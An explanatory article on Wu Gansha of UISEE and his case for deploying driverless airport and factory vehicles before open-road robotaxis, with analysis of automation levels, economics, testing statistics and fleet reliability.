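# Wu Gansha on autonomous-driving safety and deploying driverless vehicles in bounded places first

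## Who Wu Gansha is and what the terms mean

Wu Gansha is a Chinese engineer and the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of UISEE (驭势科技, or Yushi Keji), a Beijing company that develops driving systems for driverless vehicles. Its main business is commercial vehicles, such as the tractors that pull baggage carts at airports. Since at least 2017, Wu has argued that driverless vehicles should start in bounded places, such as airports, factories and campuses, and move to ordinary streets later. Other companies went straight to the streets with driverless taxis. The choice matters for safety because a driverless vehicle has no one aboard to correct its mistakes, and how many unfamiliar situations it meets depends largely on where it drives.

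### From Intel to UISEE

Wu worked at Intel, the American chipmaker, for 16 years, according to Lei Diwang's *Yushi Technology is listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2026). 林 (Lin Zichuan, 2026), in the Leiphone profile *江湖已变，旧梦未改，吴甘沙的自动驾驶十年*, writes that Wu began in human-computer interaction, found it a poor fit and asked in the second year to move to a core technology team. Wu rose from engineer to head of Intel's research institute in China, a post that Liu (2017), in *UISEE Finds a Shortcut for Driverless Cars*, calls director of Intel Labs China.

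UISEE dates its founding to February 2016. In the history chapter of its draft prospectus, *歷史、發展及公司架構*, it lists five co-founders by surname: Wu, Jiang, Zhou, Peng and Zhao. According to Lei Diwang, Wu said on the day of the listing that they came from three groups. Wu led a group of Intel specialists that included Zhou and Peng. DeepGlint, a Chinese computer-vision company that Zhao had founded, contributed a team it had incubated to work on vision for driving. Jiang, who had led a university team to a driverless-vehicle championship, represented the academics. Wu called DeepGlint an initiator of UISEE rather than an investor, which explains why it held 7.89% before the listing.

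林 writes that UISEE, as a young company, tried robotaxis, driverless minibuses, delivery vehicles and even developing a whole car, then cut each of them back. In 2019 Hong Kong's airport, a customer for two years by then, insisted that the vehicles run with nobody aboard, because only that would bring its costs down. UISEE gave up part of its other business to meet the demand. Wu had recommended closed sites two years earlier, so the Hong Kong contract strengthened a preference he already held.

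UISEE sells to businesses. According to its prospectus of 12 May 2026, *Global Offering*, some buy complete vehicles with the driving system built in, while others buy custom software or kits that add the system to their own vehicles. Airports and factories can also lease a vehicle before deciding whether to buy. The remaining customers are manufacturers of commercial vehicles and passenger cars. Outside manufacturers build the vehicles, and UISEE installs its computers and its driving software, U-Drive, at a centre in Jiaxing, Zhejiang province. Hong Kong's airport uses UISEE's tractors, shuttle buses and patrol cars. Passenger cars are a sideline that UISEE says it continues because the test data help improve its algorithms.

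"AI driver" is UISEE's name for its driving system when sold as a continuing service. The customer owns the vehicle and pays for the driving. In *AI司机能否成为“新劳动力”* (2026), an interview by the financial newswire Cailian Press (财联社), Wu said UISEE could charge per AI driver, by distance or by hours of use. He hopes to deploy a million AI drivers within five to ten years at about $10,000 a year each, which would bring in $10 billion annually. According to the prospectus, UISEE expects its operation and maintenance services to evolve gradually into AI driver subscriptions, although 林 writes as though UISEE had already switched. UISEE earned RMB 7.4 million from those services in 2025, out of total revenue of RMB 328 million.

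### Ownership and listing

UISEE's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 20 May 2026, the date expected in the prospectus and later confirmed by 杨 (Yang Liang, 2026) in *驭势科技正式纳入港股通*. The company offered 14,461,200 shares at HK$60.30 each, or HK$872 million before costs. Since 7 September, investors in mainland China have also been able to buy the shares through the Stock Connect trading link.

Wu's personal stake in UISEE fell from 16.44% to 14.98% with the listing, according to Lei Diwang. It was worth about HK$1.3 billion at the market value reported that day, about HK$8.8 billion. Wu's voting power is larger, because Jiang, Zhou and Peng have agreed to vote as Wu does. UISEE's prospectus puts the combined holding of these four and Beijing Simaju, a vehicle for employees' shares, at 32.35% after the offering. The individual stakes in Lei Diwang's report add up to 32.34%.

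Wu therefore gains if airports and investors agree that driverless vehicles should start in bounded sites, and stands to lose if they wait for the robotaxi companies. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but figures from Wu or UISEE need support from someone without a stake in the outcome. The prospectus is the most useful of the company's own documents because it includes unfavorable facts, such as net losses in every year since the company's founding, but the Hong Kong stock exchange takes no responsibility for its accuracy.

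### The levels of automation

Wu and UISEE use the automation levels defined by SAE International, an engineers' association, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (driving anywhere a person could). Levels 2, 3 and 4, the ones that matter here, differ in what people must do when something goes wrong.

A tractor pulling baggage carts across an airport's apron, where aircraft park, load and refuel, could edge towards a taxiway if its satellite positioning shifted by a few metres. In *驭势科技CEO谈机场无人驾驶*, a report for the business-news outlet Yicai, 葛 (Ge Hui, 2026) cites Wu's warning that any such drift could put a vehicle on a taxiway.

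| Level | Who drives the tractor | Who must notice the fault | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 (driver assistance) | The system steers and controls speed; a driver watches the way ahead | The driver | The driver, at once |
| Level 3 | The system, in limited conditions; the driver may look away | The system, which then alerts the driver | The driver, when the system asks |
| Level 4 | The system, within stated limits; the cab may be empty | The system | The system, which must reach a safe state without human help |

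At Level 2 the tractor's software may never detect the error, and an attentive driver steers back. Some companies, including UISEE, also sell "L2+" products, which add functions such as automated navigation and parking but still leave the driver responsible.

Level 3 is awkward because drivers may stop watching the road but must still respond when the system signals. In Antai College's *Professor JIANG Wei* (2024), Jiang Wei of Shanghai Jiao Tong University described the level as a change in who bears responsibility, with people allowed to turn their attention away from driving and "only play a supervisory role". Wu has said that drivers at this level can check their phones or read books, but someone reading a book supervises very little. On an airport apron, that driver would have to look up, work out where the taxiway is and take the wheel within seconds.

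At Level 4 there may be no driver in the cab to take over, or to notice a position error that the system has missed. Control-room staff can help get a stranded tractor moving again, but the tractor has to be safe before they intervene. Stopping does not always make it safe, because a tractor that halts on a taxiway is an obstacle to aircraft.

### Where the system may drive, and what it may meet there

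A level means little without the operational design domain, the stated conditions of place, speed, weather and traffic in which a system is designed to work. For the tractor, this might be a fixed set of routes between the cargo terminal and the aircraft stands, below a certain speed, in any weather milder than a blizzard. A tractor confined to those routes and a taxi crossing a city at rush hour can both be Level 4, although the taxi's task is far harder.

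"Closed scenario" is UISEE's term for a site with controlled access, such as an airport apron, a factory, a port or a mine. An open road is a public road with ordinary traffic. According to UISEE, outdoor operation in closed scenarios generally faces no regulatory restriction in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, while open scenarios require approvals or licences that the customer must obtain. Wu told 财联社 that closed sites can still be complex, citing airports, where the tractors share the apron with aircraft, fuel trucks and other vehicles. In the 2017 interview, he also spoke of "semi-open" environments, such as a link between a metro station and a residential community, which is close to an ordinary street.

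UISEE's market share depends heavily on which closed scenarios are counted. Its prospectus cites estimates by the research firm Frost & Sullivan that give the company 90.5% of the market, by 2025 revenue, for Level 4 systems for commercial vehicles at airports in Greater China, but 3.1% across all closed scenarios in the region.

A safety driver is a person in the vehicle who is ready to take over from the automated system. Sixth Tone (2020) reported that a human driver still sat at the wheel when the ride-hailing company Didi opened its self-driving taxis to passengers in Shanghai in 2020. Developers may intend such a car to operate at Level 4, but while a safety driver is present, safety depends partly on human attention, much as it does at Level 2. Kilometres driven with and without a safety driver are therefore different kinds of evidence about the system's safety. UISEE counts kilometres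 that it calls 真无人 ("truly driverless").

A robotaxi is a Level 4 car that carries paying passengers on open roads. According to Leiphone's *马斯克Cybercab还没交卷，中国无人车已经卷到伦敦街头*, most of the industry sees a service that picks up and drops off passengers anywhere as the ultimate test of the technology. Actual services can be more limited. The first commercial robotaxis in Shanghai's Lin-gang district covered 58 locations and ran from 8 am to 8 pm, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *First group of robotaxis in Lin-gang begin commercial operations*.

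The long tail consists of the many rare situations that a driving system seldom or never meets in training and testing. There are so many that a vehicle that drives far enough will keep encountering new ones. *Robotaxi商业化白皮书*, a white paper from the consultancy Roland Berger, lists the long tail first among the obstacles to commercial service. According to 雷峰网, Elon Musk of Tesla has said that unsupervised driving needs data from at least about 16 billion kilometres. Bounded sites have a long tail too. Wu told 葛 that extreme snow at Urumqi's airport offers only one chance a year to collect data.

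### Wu's public statements

Wu's longest early statement is the interview that Liu conducted in June 2017 for CKGSB Knowledge, the magazine of a Chinese business school. Liu printed the answers in the first person and in English, but did not indicate whether Wu had answered in English. In them, Wu explains why he chose slow vehicles and closed or semi-open sites, and gives a timetable of trial operations in late 2017 and possible mass production in 2018. The timetable was optimistic, since in 2019, by 林's account, UISEE was still trying to convince Hong Kong's airport with one vehicle, which ran at three or four in the morning and towed nothing. Wu had once imagined Beijing in 2026 with a million private cars and two million driverless taxis.

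In September 2022 Wu spoke at an automotive finance forum in Beijing. China Daily's *Uisee CEO* (2022) quotes him as saying that before large-scale use on public roads, autonomous vehicles must "cause less deaths than human drivers". It paraphrases the forecasts of Level 3 in some traffic by 2025 and, as an industry consensus, commercial fleets on public roads by 2030. Wang and Yuan's *UISEE CEO bullish on China's autonomous driving* (2025) quotes Wu on working with local industries abroad but does not discuss safety.

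More was published about Wu in 2026, when UISEE was selling shares. The English text of Lei Diwang's report from the day of the listing is a machine translation. It gives DeepGlint two different wrong names, places Jiang at two universities and calls Wu both "he" and "she". Its ownership figures match the prospectus, but its quotations are reliable only in outline. In them, Wu looked back on a first decade of survival and expected the second to bring the commercial success of autonomous driving. The Leiphone profile, published in Chinese in June, is mostly paraphrase. In it, Lin reports that Wu compared Waymo, the American robotaxi company, to a 100-metre sprinter and UISEE to a decathlete, good at many events without being the fastest in any.

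Three Chinese articles from August matter most for Wu's present position. UISEE held an event at Urumqi's airport on 13 August to announce a mileage record. The date comes from 中金在线's *天山国际机场160万公里极寒场景规模化稳定运营，驭势科技刷新机场无人驾驶规模标杆* (2026), which reads like a company release. 葛 reported from the event, and so did the car-technology outlet Chedongxi, in 网易's *国仁对话驭势科技吴甘沙* (2026). Cailian Press published its interview on 21 August with the same mileage figure. The three articles don't independently confirm the figure, because it came from UISEE each time.

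These articles quote Wu in Chinese in places. One quotation, which Ge used as a headline, translates as "At an airport, 99.9 points of safety equal 0 points." Wu's order of deployment appears only in the reporters' summaries, which differ. Chedongxi lists airports, factories and campuses in the short term; buses, ports, city deliveries and street cleaning within three to five years; and robotaxis and long-distance freight last. The 财联社 summary also puts driverless buses and special vehicles for mines, power grids and chemical plants in the short term, and it doesn't mention robotaxis.

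Wu also told Chedongxi that UISEE would announce international partnerships at a trade fair in Lisbon the following month. Gasgoo's *UISEE Partners with Lufthansa to Launch Level 4 Autonomous Driving* (2026), published on 24 September, reports one of them, a Level 4 project the two companies plan at Munich Airport. On the same day, the broadcaster CNA published *UISEE Technology sees growing commercial demand for fully autonomous driving solutions* (Tan, 2026), a video interview with Wu from the FutureChina Global Forum.

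## The case for starting in airports, factories and campuses

In the 2017 interview, Wu told Liu that UISEE had chosen slow vehicles and closed or semi-open sites because they could reach the market much faster. He gave three reasons. AI could not handle situations it had never encountered, so the vehicle should operate where few would arise. Low speed would keep an accident from getting worse. Driverless vehicles also needed signs, charging and network coverage, which a site could supply but a city could not. By 2026 Wu had added a fourth reason, the price of the technology.

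### Limiting what the vehicle can meet

Wu said the AI of 2017 did perfectly what people had taught it but could not handle anything else. It could not reason by analogy or apply one case to another, so a new situation might make it react wrongly and cause an accident. New situations can arise at any moment on an ordinary street. Wu said accidents would become much rarer in a fixed environment "because we will be able to test all possible conditions".

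A fixed route can still have many moving things on it. In March 2025, two of UISEE's tractors began towing cargo along predefined routes at Hangzhou's airport, where they had to steer around aircraft, ground staff and other moving obstacles, according to Gabriella (2025), in *UISEE begins unmanned vehicle trial operations at Hangzhou Xiaoshan International Airport*. Even on a short route, if twenty things can each be present or absent, such as a fuel truck on the left, a worker crouching by a wheel, wet ground or low sun, there are 2^20 combinations, a little over a million, without counting differences in speed. Engineers can skip most of them because most of these things don't affect each other. The dangerous combinations are those in which they do, and nobody has a full list of those in advance.

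In its prospectus, UISEE reports that it has dealt with more than 9,600 "corner cases", the industry's name for situations at the edge of what a system can handle. It has also collected over 3,200 long-tail scenarios in 4.6 million kilometres of airport driving, including temporary roadworks and questions of right of way. That is about one scenario for every 1,400 km, but Wu's argument depends on whether new scenarios are getting rarer, which an average doesn't show. Ten new scenarios in the last million kilometres would mean the list is nearly complete, while 700 would mean it is still growing at about the average rate. UISEE also writes that the next version of its software will address "corner case non-convergence", meaning that the list of odd cases keeps growing. It intends that version for open roads, so the phrase may not describe airports.

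Airports also have hazards that streets lack. Gasgoo's *L4 Autonomous Driving Starts to Do the Math* describes a planned Chinese standard for driverless airport vehicles that would keep 42 general test scenarios, drop 32 general clauses that don't apply to airports, and add 28 airport-specific scenarios. Two-fifths of the scenarios would be new to a company that had only tested on roads. According to 葛's report from Urumqi, Wu now says airports are harder than ordinary settings because aprons have no lane lines and aircraft taking off and landing disturb satellite positioning. Yet the industry chapter of UISEE's prospectus says testing is easier at closed sites because their roads and traffic are typically fixed. UISEE benefits from both descriptions, because predictable sites reassure customers and the difficulty of working in airports keeps rivals out.

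In 2017 Wu also proposed simulation as an answer to the problem of coverage. He told Liu that simulators with random conditions were the most promising source of data, and cited AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself. Go can be simulated completely because it has a fixed board and a few rules, but a simulated airport apron contains only what engineers have recorded or thought of. Simulation is therefore a poor way to find unknown hazards, though it can produce endless variations on known ones.

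The main advantage of a bounded site is that somebody is in charge of it. An airport decides who enters the site and trains them. It can give tractors priority at a crossing, or stop them in a blizzard. After a near miss with a badly parked loader, it can forbid parking there. A robotaxi company doesn't have this control over a city's streets. This supports a more modest claim than Wu's: surprises come less often on a bounded site, and the operator can remove some of their causes.

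### Keeping an accident small

Wu's second reason was that people could keep the situation under control after a first mistake if the car was moving slowly in known surroundings. On an open road, a car that hits another should stop, but it might keep driving and do more damage.

Physics supports Wu's case for starting at low speeds. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. Under firm braking of 5 m/s², it needs about 3 m to stop from 20 km/h and 19 m from 50 km/h. A half-second reaction time adds about 3 m at the lower speed and 7 m at the higher. The vehicle's kinetic energy, ½*mv*², also grows with the square of its speed, so it is 6.25 times as great at 50 km/h as at 20 km/h.

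Towing a heavy load takes away much of the safety that low speed provides. Suppose a tractor's carts weigh three times as much as the tractor and have no brakes of their own. The tractor's brakes must then slow four times the mass, so the deceleration drops to 1.25 m/s² and the stopping distance from 20 km/h rises to about 12 m. The train also has four times the kinetic energy of the tractor alone at the same speed, or nearly two-thirds of what the tractor alone would have at 50 km/h. Brakes on the carts would help, but the general problem is a familiar one. UISEE's prospectus lists heavy weight, long braking distances and numerous blind spots among the reasons commercial vehicles are prone to accidents.

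Low speed also offers limited protection in Wu's own example. If the software hasn't registered a collision, the vehicle will keep pushing forward at 20 km/h as it would at 50. The lower speed gives someone in the control room more time to intervene, but only if that person notices. On an apron, even a slow tractor can end up on a taxiway. According to 葛, Wu said at Urumqi that a small error in the physical world can be a devastating disaster, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that slow vehicles on known ground keep accidents small.

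Xinzhou Wu, who led autonomous driving at the carmaker Xpeng in 2020, reasoned in a similar way. That year he doubted that robotaxis would succeed soon and preferred delivery robots and long-haul trucks, according to Pan in *Chinese Tesla rival Xpeng steers clear of robotaxis*. Delivery robots were less risky because they were slow, and trucks drove on highways, which are more structured than city streets. But highway trucks are also heavy and fast, so a predictable road doesn't always mean a low speed. Wu Gansha, by contrast, leaves long-distance freight until last.

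### What the site supplies

The third reason was infrastructure. Wu told Liu that even Beijing still had patches of weak 4G signal, and that no big city could yet offer the special road signs, charging stations and WiFi that driverless vehicles needed. He hoped to help plan new towns and villages so that their roads would suit the vehicles. An airport or factory is simpler because one owner can put chargers and transmitters wherever the tractors need them, and also benefits from them.

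The drawback is that if vehicles rely on their surroundings, somebody has to prepare those surroundings again at every new airport and connect the vehicles to that airport's own systems. Wu told Gasgoo that a significant part of the early work at Urumqi was linking the vehicles to the airport's dispatch system, which now sends them their arrival times at aircraft stands.

UISEE says in its prospectus that deployment took three years at a major airport in north-western China and 18 months at Changi in Singapore. In Hong Kong, the time fell from about two years for the 2019 deployment to one year for the 2023 deployment and half a year for the 2025 one. At Urumqi, a later batch of 40 tractors took less than a month, according to Gasgoo. The shortest times come from airports where UISEE was already working, so they indicate how long it takes to add vehicles, while Changi's 18 months is a better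 guide to how long it takes to start at a new airport.

Wu told Gasgoo that 100,000 AI drivers might one day be spread over 10,000 locations, and that the business could not grow if engineers had to spend two months at each. Even with one engineer per location, this would take nearly 1,700 years of work, and the revenue from an average of only ten vehicles would have to cover the cost at each location. UISEE's goal is a vehicle that works "out of the box".

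Customers bear some of the cost too. UISEE tells investors that an airport that changed suppliers would have to buy and test new equipment, replace the management software, move its data and retrain its staff. UISEE presents this as protection against competitors, but it may make an airport hesitate to place a first order.

UISEE has been trying to make its vehicles less dependent on the site. According to the prospectus, the current version of U-Drive relies less on high-precision maps, and the vehicles can keep working through network outages. As the vehicles need less support from their surroundings, whether an airport or a city, the third reason for preferring a bounded site gets weaker. The Munich Airport project that Gasgoo reported will show how much of its earlier work UISEE can reuse under different rules and with different systems.

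### The golden shovel

Wu's newer argument is financial. He told Gasgoo that an early driving system is like a "golden shovel", so expensive that its owner has to "dig in rich mines first". The rich mines are places where each vehicle saves a lot of money.

UISEE estimates that one driverless tractor at Hong Kong's airport replaces roughly four drivers. Gasgoo's *UISEE Lists on Hong Kong Stock Exchange*, published in May 2026, multiplies this by 56 tractors to get a total of more than 200 drivers replaced. The prospectus gives a slightly lower figure of 3.5 drivers per tractor at key customers' sites, which would make the total 196. Both figures are plausible for a vehicle that runs day and night, because filling one seat for all 168 hours of a week takes four people working 42 hours each, or three and a half working 48. A tractor needed for only one shift a day replaces about one driver.

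A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In 2025 UISEE earned RMB 195.2 million from vehicle sales and related services and counted 216 vehicles, or about RMB 900,000 per vehicle. Over an assumed five-year life, that is RMB 180,000 a year. The table subtracts this from the wages saved at two invented wage levels. It leaves out maintenance, energy and the price of the ordinary tractor the customer no longer has to buy.

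| Yearly cost of one driver | Vehicle runs day and night (replaces four) | Vehicle stands idle half the time (replaces two) | Vehicle runs one shift (replaces one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMB 200,000 | saves 620,000 | saves 220,000 | saves 20,000 |
| RMB 60,000 | saves 60,000 | loses 60,000 | loses 120,000 |

The vehicle barely pays for itself on a single shift where drivers are expensive, and must run almost continuously to do so where they are cheap. Gasgoo gives no calculation but likewise says the economics fail where labour is cheap and vehicles are little used, even if the technology works. According to Pan, Xinzhou Wu used the wage argument against Chinese robotaxis in 2020, telling reporters that drivers and fares were cheaper in China than in Western markets.

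The four-driver estimate may also overstate the labor savings. Somebody still has to hitch the carts, plug in the charger and load the baggage, and if the drivers used to do some of this work, the airport can't cut all four jobs. UISEE is therefore working on automatic hitching, charging and loading.

Airports are unusually good sites for this kind of saving. According to the industry chapter of UISEE's prospectus, labour makes up only about 20% of a truck's lifetime cost, so in ordinary haulage even a free driving system would cut that cost by about a fifth, plus any energy savings. At airports, work goes on around the clock, amid engine noise and in temperatures that can range from −30°C to 50°C, which makes drivers hard to find and expensive to replace.

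### From the limits of AI to the cost of the system

The cost argument predates the golden shovel. In 2019 Hong Kong's airport insisted on having no one in the cab, to save money. Sylvia Ma reported in the South China Morning Post that the Hong Kong fleet was helping with labour shortages and cutting costs. At the time, UISEE's vehicles had covered 700,000 km without a driver, compared with about 9.2 million km by the time of the prospectus. In 2017 UISEE had only prototypes, so Wu had no savings to point to and talked instead about what AI could and couldn't do. He used to recommend airports because they were simple enough to be safe, but now stresses how much safety they demand of a supplier.

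Better AI weakens the first of the 2017 reasons most. UISEE says it has a prototype vision-language model, a type of AI trained on images and text together, that can understand rare situations and advise the driving system. The company plans a later version of U-Drive, in development until 2028, for the most complex settings, such as robotaxis. Wu's statement that AI cannot reason from one case to another was fair in 2017 but is now out of date. If such reasoning becomes fast and reliable enough for driving, vehicles will depend much less on places where nothing new happens.

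Low speed will remain useful even if better AI makes collisions rarer, because a loaded tractor will be just as heavy when it does hit something. Slow vehicles can also tolerate longer computing delays. During a one-second delay, a vehicle travels under 6 m at 20 km/h and 14 m at 50 km/h. UISEE says that its vision-language model can run partly on remote computers in relatively low-speed settings. Remote computing needs a good network, however, which brings back some of the dependence on infrastructure that UISEE has been trying to remove.

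The golden shovel argument holds only while the technology is expensive. Wu hopes to charge $10,000 a year for an AI driver. At that price, a tractor that replaces four drivers would cost $2,500 a year for each of them, before the price of the vehicle, and many less lucrative sites would be worth automating. The argument can also favor open roads, since robotaxi companies have chosen a lucrative market in busy cities, as Gasgoo points out. Airports are a small market by comparison. In the prospectus, Frost & Sullivan estimates the 2025 market for Level 4 commercial vehicle systems in Greater China at RMB 98.9 million for airports and RMB 6.5 billion for open scenarios, mainly deliveries and buses. UISEE already relies less on airports, which brought in 71.2% of its revenue from vehicle sales and leasing in 2023 and 38.9% in 2025.

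## Testing and reliability once the driver is removed

A driverless tractor saves wages only when nobody is in the cab, but drivers do more than steer. They notice and correct problems, often before anyone else would call them errors. They also feel a soft tyre, hear a colleague shout, and decide when the fog is too thick to go out. A company that removes the driver has to find another way to do each of these jobs.

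### Why good driver assistance is not enough

According to UISEE's prospectus, China's national standard requires a Level 4 system to carry out a "minimum risk strategy" by itself if something goes wrong and the user doesn't respond. A Level 2 system doesn't have to do this, however well it performs.

Suppose a Level 2 system makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 km, and an attentive driver catches 99 out of 100. One mistake gets through every 100,000 km with the driver, but every 1,000 km without. To be as safe as before, the software must make a hundredth as many mistakes or catch nearly all of them itself. Catching them is difficult because an error in perception can leave every later calculation looking normal. For example, software that mistakes a dark cart for empty ground will plan a smooth path through the cart.

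Engineers therefore have to replace the driver's judgement with detection (noticing that something is wrong), fallback (reaching a safe state) and recovery (getting back to work). Wu doesn't appear to have discussed the gap between driver assistance and driverless operation in any published interview, so this reasoning shouldn't be taken as his.

Other companies disagree about how wide the gap is between assisted and driverless systems. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that deploying driverless vehicles safely at scale takes more than better AI. Momenta, a Chinese company that works on both kinds of system, sees them as two stages of one continuum, with shared data, software architecture and safety validation, according to S&P Global's *Momenta's insights on ADAS and robo-taxi development*.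 Both companies have a commercial interest in their positions, since Waymo has a head start of more than 15 years to protect and Momenta's assisted-driving business is worth more if it leads to Level 4. Both could be partly right, because software that recognises a pedestrian can serve either product, but a Level 2 car doesn't need a fallback that works with nobody aboard.

### From prototypes to an empty cab

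In June 2017 UISEE had only prototypes, which Wu said were in "live verification testing". It had tested shuttles at Guangzhou's Baiyun airport and planned to test them in commercial complexes and industrial parks. It would then run trial operations under contract with partners, collecting data and checking that every module performed properly. Wu told Liu that more data would come from UISEE's own cars, from carmakers and rental companies, and from simulators.

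Wu didn't tell Liu what result would count as a pass, or when the people monitoring the trials could stop monitoring them. Checking each module separately isn't enough, because modules that work well on their own can fail together. If the perception software reports a cart half a second late and the planning software treats the report as current, the tractor brakes too late.

UISEE began testing at Hong Kong's airport in 2018 with a safety driver aboard. The city's Civil Aviation Department approved operation without drivers in December 2019, and larger-scale operation followed in 2023. UISEE says it has made more than 70 rounds of software changes there. Earlier test results may not hold after each change, since an adjustment that helps in heavy rain may make the vehicle worse at something else. Developers check for this with regression testing, which means rerunning old test cases on the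 new software.

UISEE does much of its testing in simulation, on models of real road networks, where it checks whether a vehicle drives safely and smoothly and can get through. UISEE says that automatically generating test cases for several vehicles meeting at an intersection made developing such cases over a thousand times more efficient. If most of these cases are alike, however, the evidence they provide grows much less than their number. The company also uses generative AI to produce unlikely situations.

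The company's scenario library holds more than 100 scenarios, with settings that engineers can reuse when they adapt the software to a similar site or vehicle. They then check the resulting settings in simulation and on a real vehicle. Reusing settings saves work, but the engineers must still find out how the new site differs from the old one.

UISEE typically drives a vehicle for 100 km before delivering it to a customer in mainland China and 500 km before delivering it elsewhere. If failures occur at random, once every *m* km on average, the chance of driving *n* km without one is e^(−*n*/*m*). A vehicle that fails every 167 km on average would therefore complete a 500 km test without a failure about 5% of the time. The test can reveal a loose connector or a badly aimed sensor, but it provides very little evidence about rare failures.

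In a four-month trial at Hangzhou's airport, UISEE's tractors covered just over 1,500 km. Even with no failures, that distance would show with 95% confidence only that the tractors fail less than about once every 500 km. Gabriella reports that the system reduced "manual operation risks" by more than 90%, but doesn't explain how this was measured. Serious accidents with human drivers are presumably much rarer than one every 500 km, so a trial of this length couldn't show a 90% reduction in them.

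The trial was better suited to a specific local problem. Satellite signals are weak in a 700-metre tunnel in Hangzhou, so UISEE's tractors work out their position there from lane markings, signs, poles and traffic lights. Engineers can learn a lot by sending a tractor through it hundreds of times.

### Stopping safely and starting again

UISEE separates each vehicle's driving system from its safety monitor, and gives the monitor higher authority. The monitor checks the sensors, computer, communications, driving software and electronic controls. If it finds a fault, it can stop the vehicle or let the vehicle continue with reduced performance. A vehicle on a taxiway should probably move slowly out of the way before it stops.

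UISEE also duplicates critical parts so that no single failure disables the vehicle, and it combines six or seven measurements to locate the vehicle. Redundancy helps most when the backups fail for different reasons. Extra cameras don't help if snow covers them all, and heavy snow can also interfere with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

The prospectus groups these measures into five frameworks, including "functional safety", which deals with parts that break, and "expected functional safety", which deals with cases where every part works but the vehicle still does the wrong thing, such as braking hard because it mistakes steam for a wall. UISEE presented a seven-layer safety system at Urumqi, but Gasgoo doesn't list the layers, so it is unclear how they relate to the five frameworks.

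A second monitor runs on remote computers and can also send a vehicle a command to stop, but only if the command gets through. Since UISEE's vehicles can keep working through network outages, control-room staff may sometimes be unable to see or stop a moving vehicle. The onboard system then has to be safe enough without remote help.

According to Gasgoo, UISEE's operations system requires a response to an incident within seconds, remote recovery of a stopped vehicle within minutes and rescue on site within 10 minutes. Gasgoo doesn't report how often UISEE meets these requirements. Even a response within seconds comes too late to prevent a collision, since a slow tractor covers several metres in a second.

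UISEE says one support specialist can manage more than 100 vehicles. One person may be enough when faults occur one at a time, but if a snowstorm stops ten tractors at once and each needs three minutes of attention, that specialist will take half an hour to restart them all. The customer's staff or a business partner usually does the daily inspections, so even a driverless fleet needs trained people nearby.

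Remote recovery also brings back human error. In August 2025, the fallback on a driverless bus in Hong Kong worked, stopping it at an obstacle, but the bus then hit an aircraft towing vehicle because, according to UISEE, a remote operator wrongly judged that it could proceed. UISEE wants AI to handle more than 90% of remote support calls in a system due in March 2027. That would reduce the specialists' workload, but the AI would need its own safeguards against restarting a vehicle too soon.

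### Why 99 out of 100 is "still a zero"

Wu told Gasgoo that an autonomous driving system scoring 99 out of 100 is, in a sense, "still a zero", because customers will struggle to use a product that has a serious problem one day in a hundred. His point is that an airport can't plan its work around a vehicle that works well only on most days. Neither the 99 nor the 99.9 in Ge's headline is a measured threshold.

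The larger the fleet, the more likely it is that at least one vehicle will have serious trouble on a given day. Urumqi's airport has 52 driverless tractors, which carry more than 90% of its cargo and mail transfers. Suppose each has a 99% chance of getting through a day without serious trouble, independently of the others. The chance that all 52 get through the day is 0.99^52, or about 59%. At least one tractor would have serious trouble on the other 41% of days, or roughly 149 days a year.

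| Chance that one tractor has a trouble-free day | Chance that all 52 do | Days a year with trouble somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 59% | 149 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 19 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 2 |

To give the whole fleet a 99% chance of a good day, each tractor could have serious trouble only about once in 14 years.

Real faults aren't independent, however, because a blizzard or a bad software update can affect every tractor at once. If all 52 always failed together, the airport would have trouble on only 1% of days, but on those days it would lose most of its cargo transport. An airport may find it easier to cope with one broken tractor every few days than with 52 broken tractors on three or four days a year. It therefore needs to know how often many vehicles fail at once, as well as each vehicle's average failure rate.

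UISEE reports 99.8% availability at key customers' sites. It defines availability as either the share of orders that vehicles receive correctly or the share of vehicles able to work at a given time, and doesn't say which definition produced the figure. A tractor that receives an order and then gets stuck halfway would still count as a success under the first definition. Under the second, a fleet of 52 at 99.8% availability would lose about two and a half tractor-hours a day, which seems manageable unless they all fall in the busiest hour. Neither definition measures safety, since an available vehicle can still hit something.

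A high success rate can also mean frequent failures. At a solar-cell factory run by Tongwei, a UISEE customer, the vehicles had to avoid obstacles more than 99.9% of the time while making over 300 trips a day. If each trip involved one obstacle, a 99.9% success rate would allow a failure about every three days.

Some faults are also hard to retest. Wu told Gasgoo that a problem left unsolved one winter sometimes has to wait until the same weather returns the next year. Laboratories can't fully reproduce Urumqi's extreme conditions. Engineers can replay recorded sensor data to check whether new software detects objects better through snow, but a recording can't show how the tractor would have moved if the software had braked earlier.

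One good winter may not prove much either. Suppose a fault has a one-in-five chance of appearing on any blizzard day, and each winter has five blizzard days. Even if the engineers' repair does nothing, there is a 33% chance (0.8^5) that the fault won't appear the following winter. It takes three clean winters to bring that chance below 5%, and by then UISEE will probably have changed the software many times. Running more tractors would shorten the wait if the fault occurs independently in each one, but not if it depends on the storm itself.

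### Who checks the vehicles

Closed sites are still subject to some rules, although UISEE says they generally face no regulatory restriction on outdoor operation. China's Production Safety Law requires businesses to identify and control hazards at work, and the Hong Kong project needed approval from the aviation authority. Unlike a vehicle on an open road, however, a driverless tractor on a closed site may not need a general licence before it starts work.

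Rules for open roads are stricter and may become more so. A draft revision of China's road traffic law would require a qualified outside agency to test automated driving functions. It would also require a driver in the seat, ready to take over. Vehicles without manual controls would have separate rules. China hadn't adopted the draft when UISEE published its prospectus.

On a closed site, the customer has to do most of the checking. An airport has good reason to be strict, since a collision could damage an aircraft or injure its own workers. It also knows the site better than a national regulator. But it wants the savings, and may depend on the supplier for the data it needs to judge the system. A factory buying its first two tractors will probably have even less expertise.

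In December 2022 the German testing company TÜV Rheinland certified UISEE to the strictest grade of ISO 26262, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety in road vehicles. UISEE says the certification covers its software for combining data from different sensors. This is a useful check on that software, but it doesn't show that a tractor can handle a crowded airport apron.

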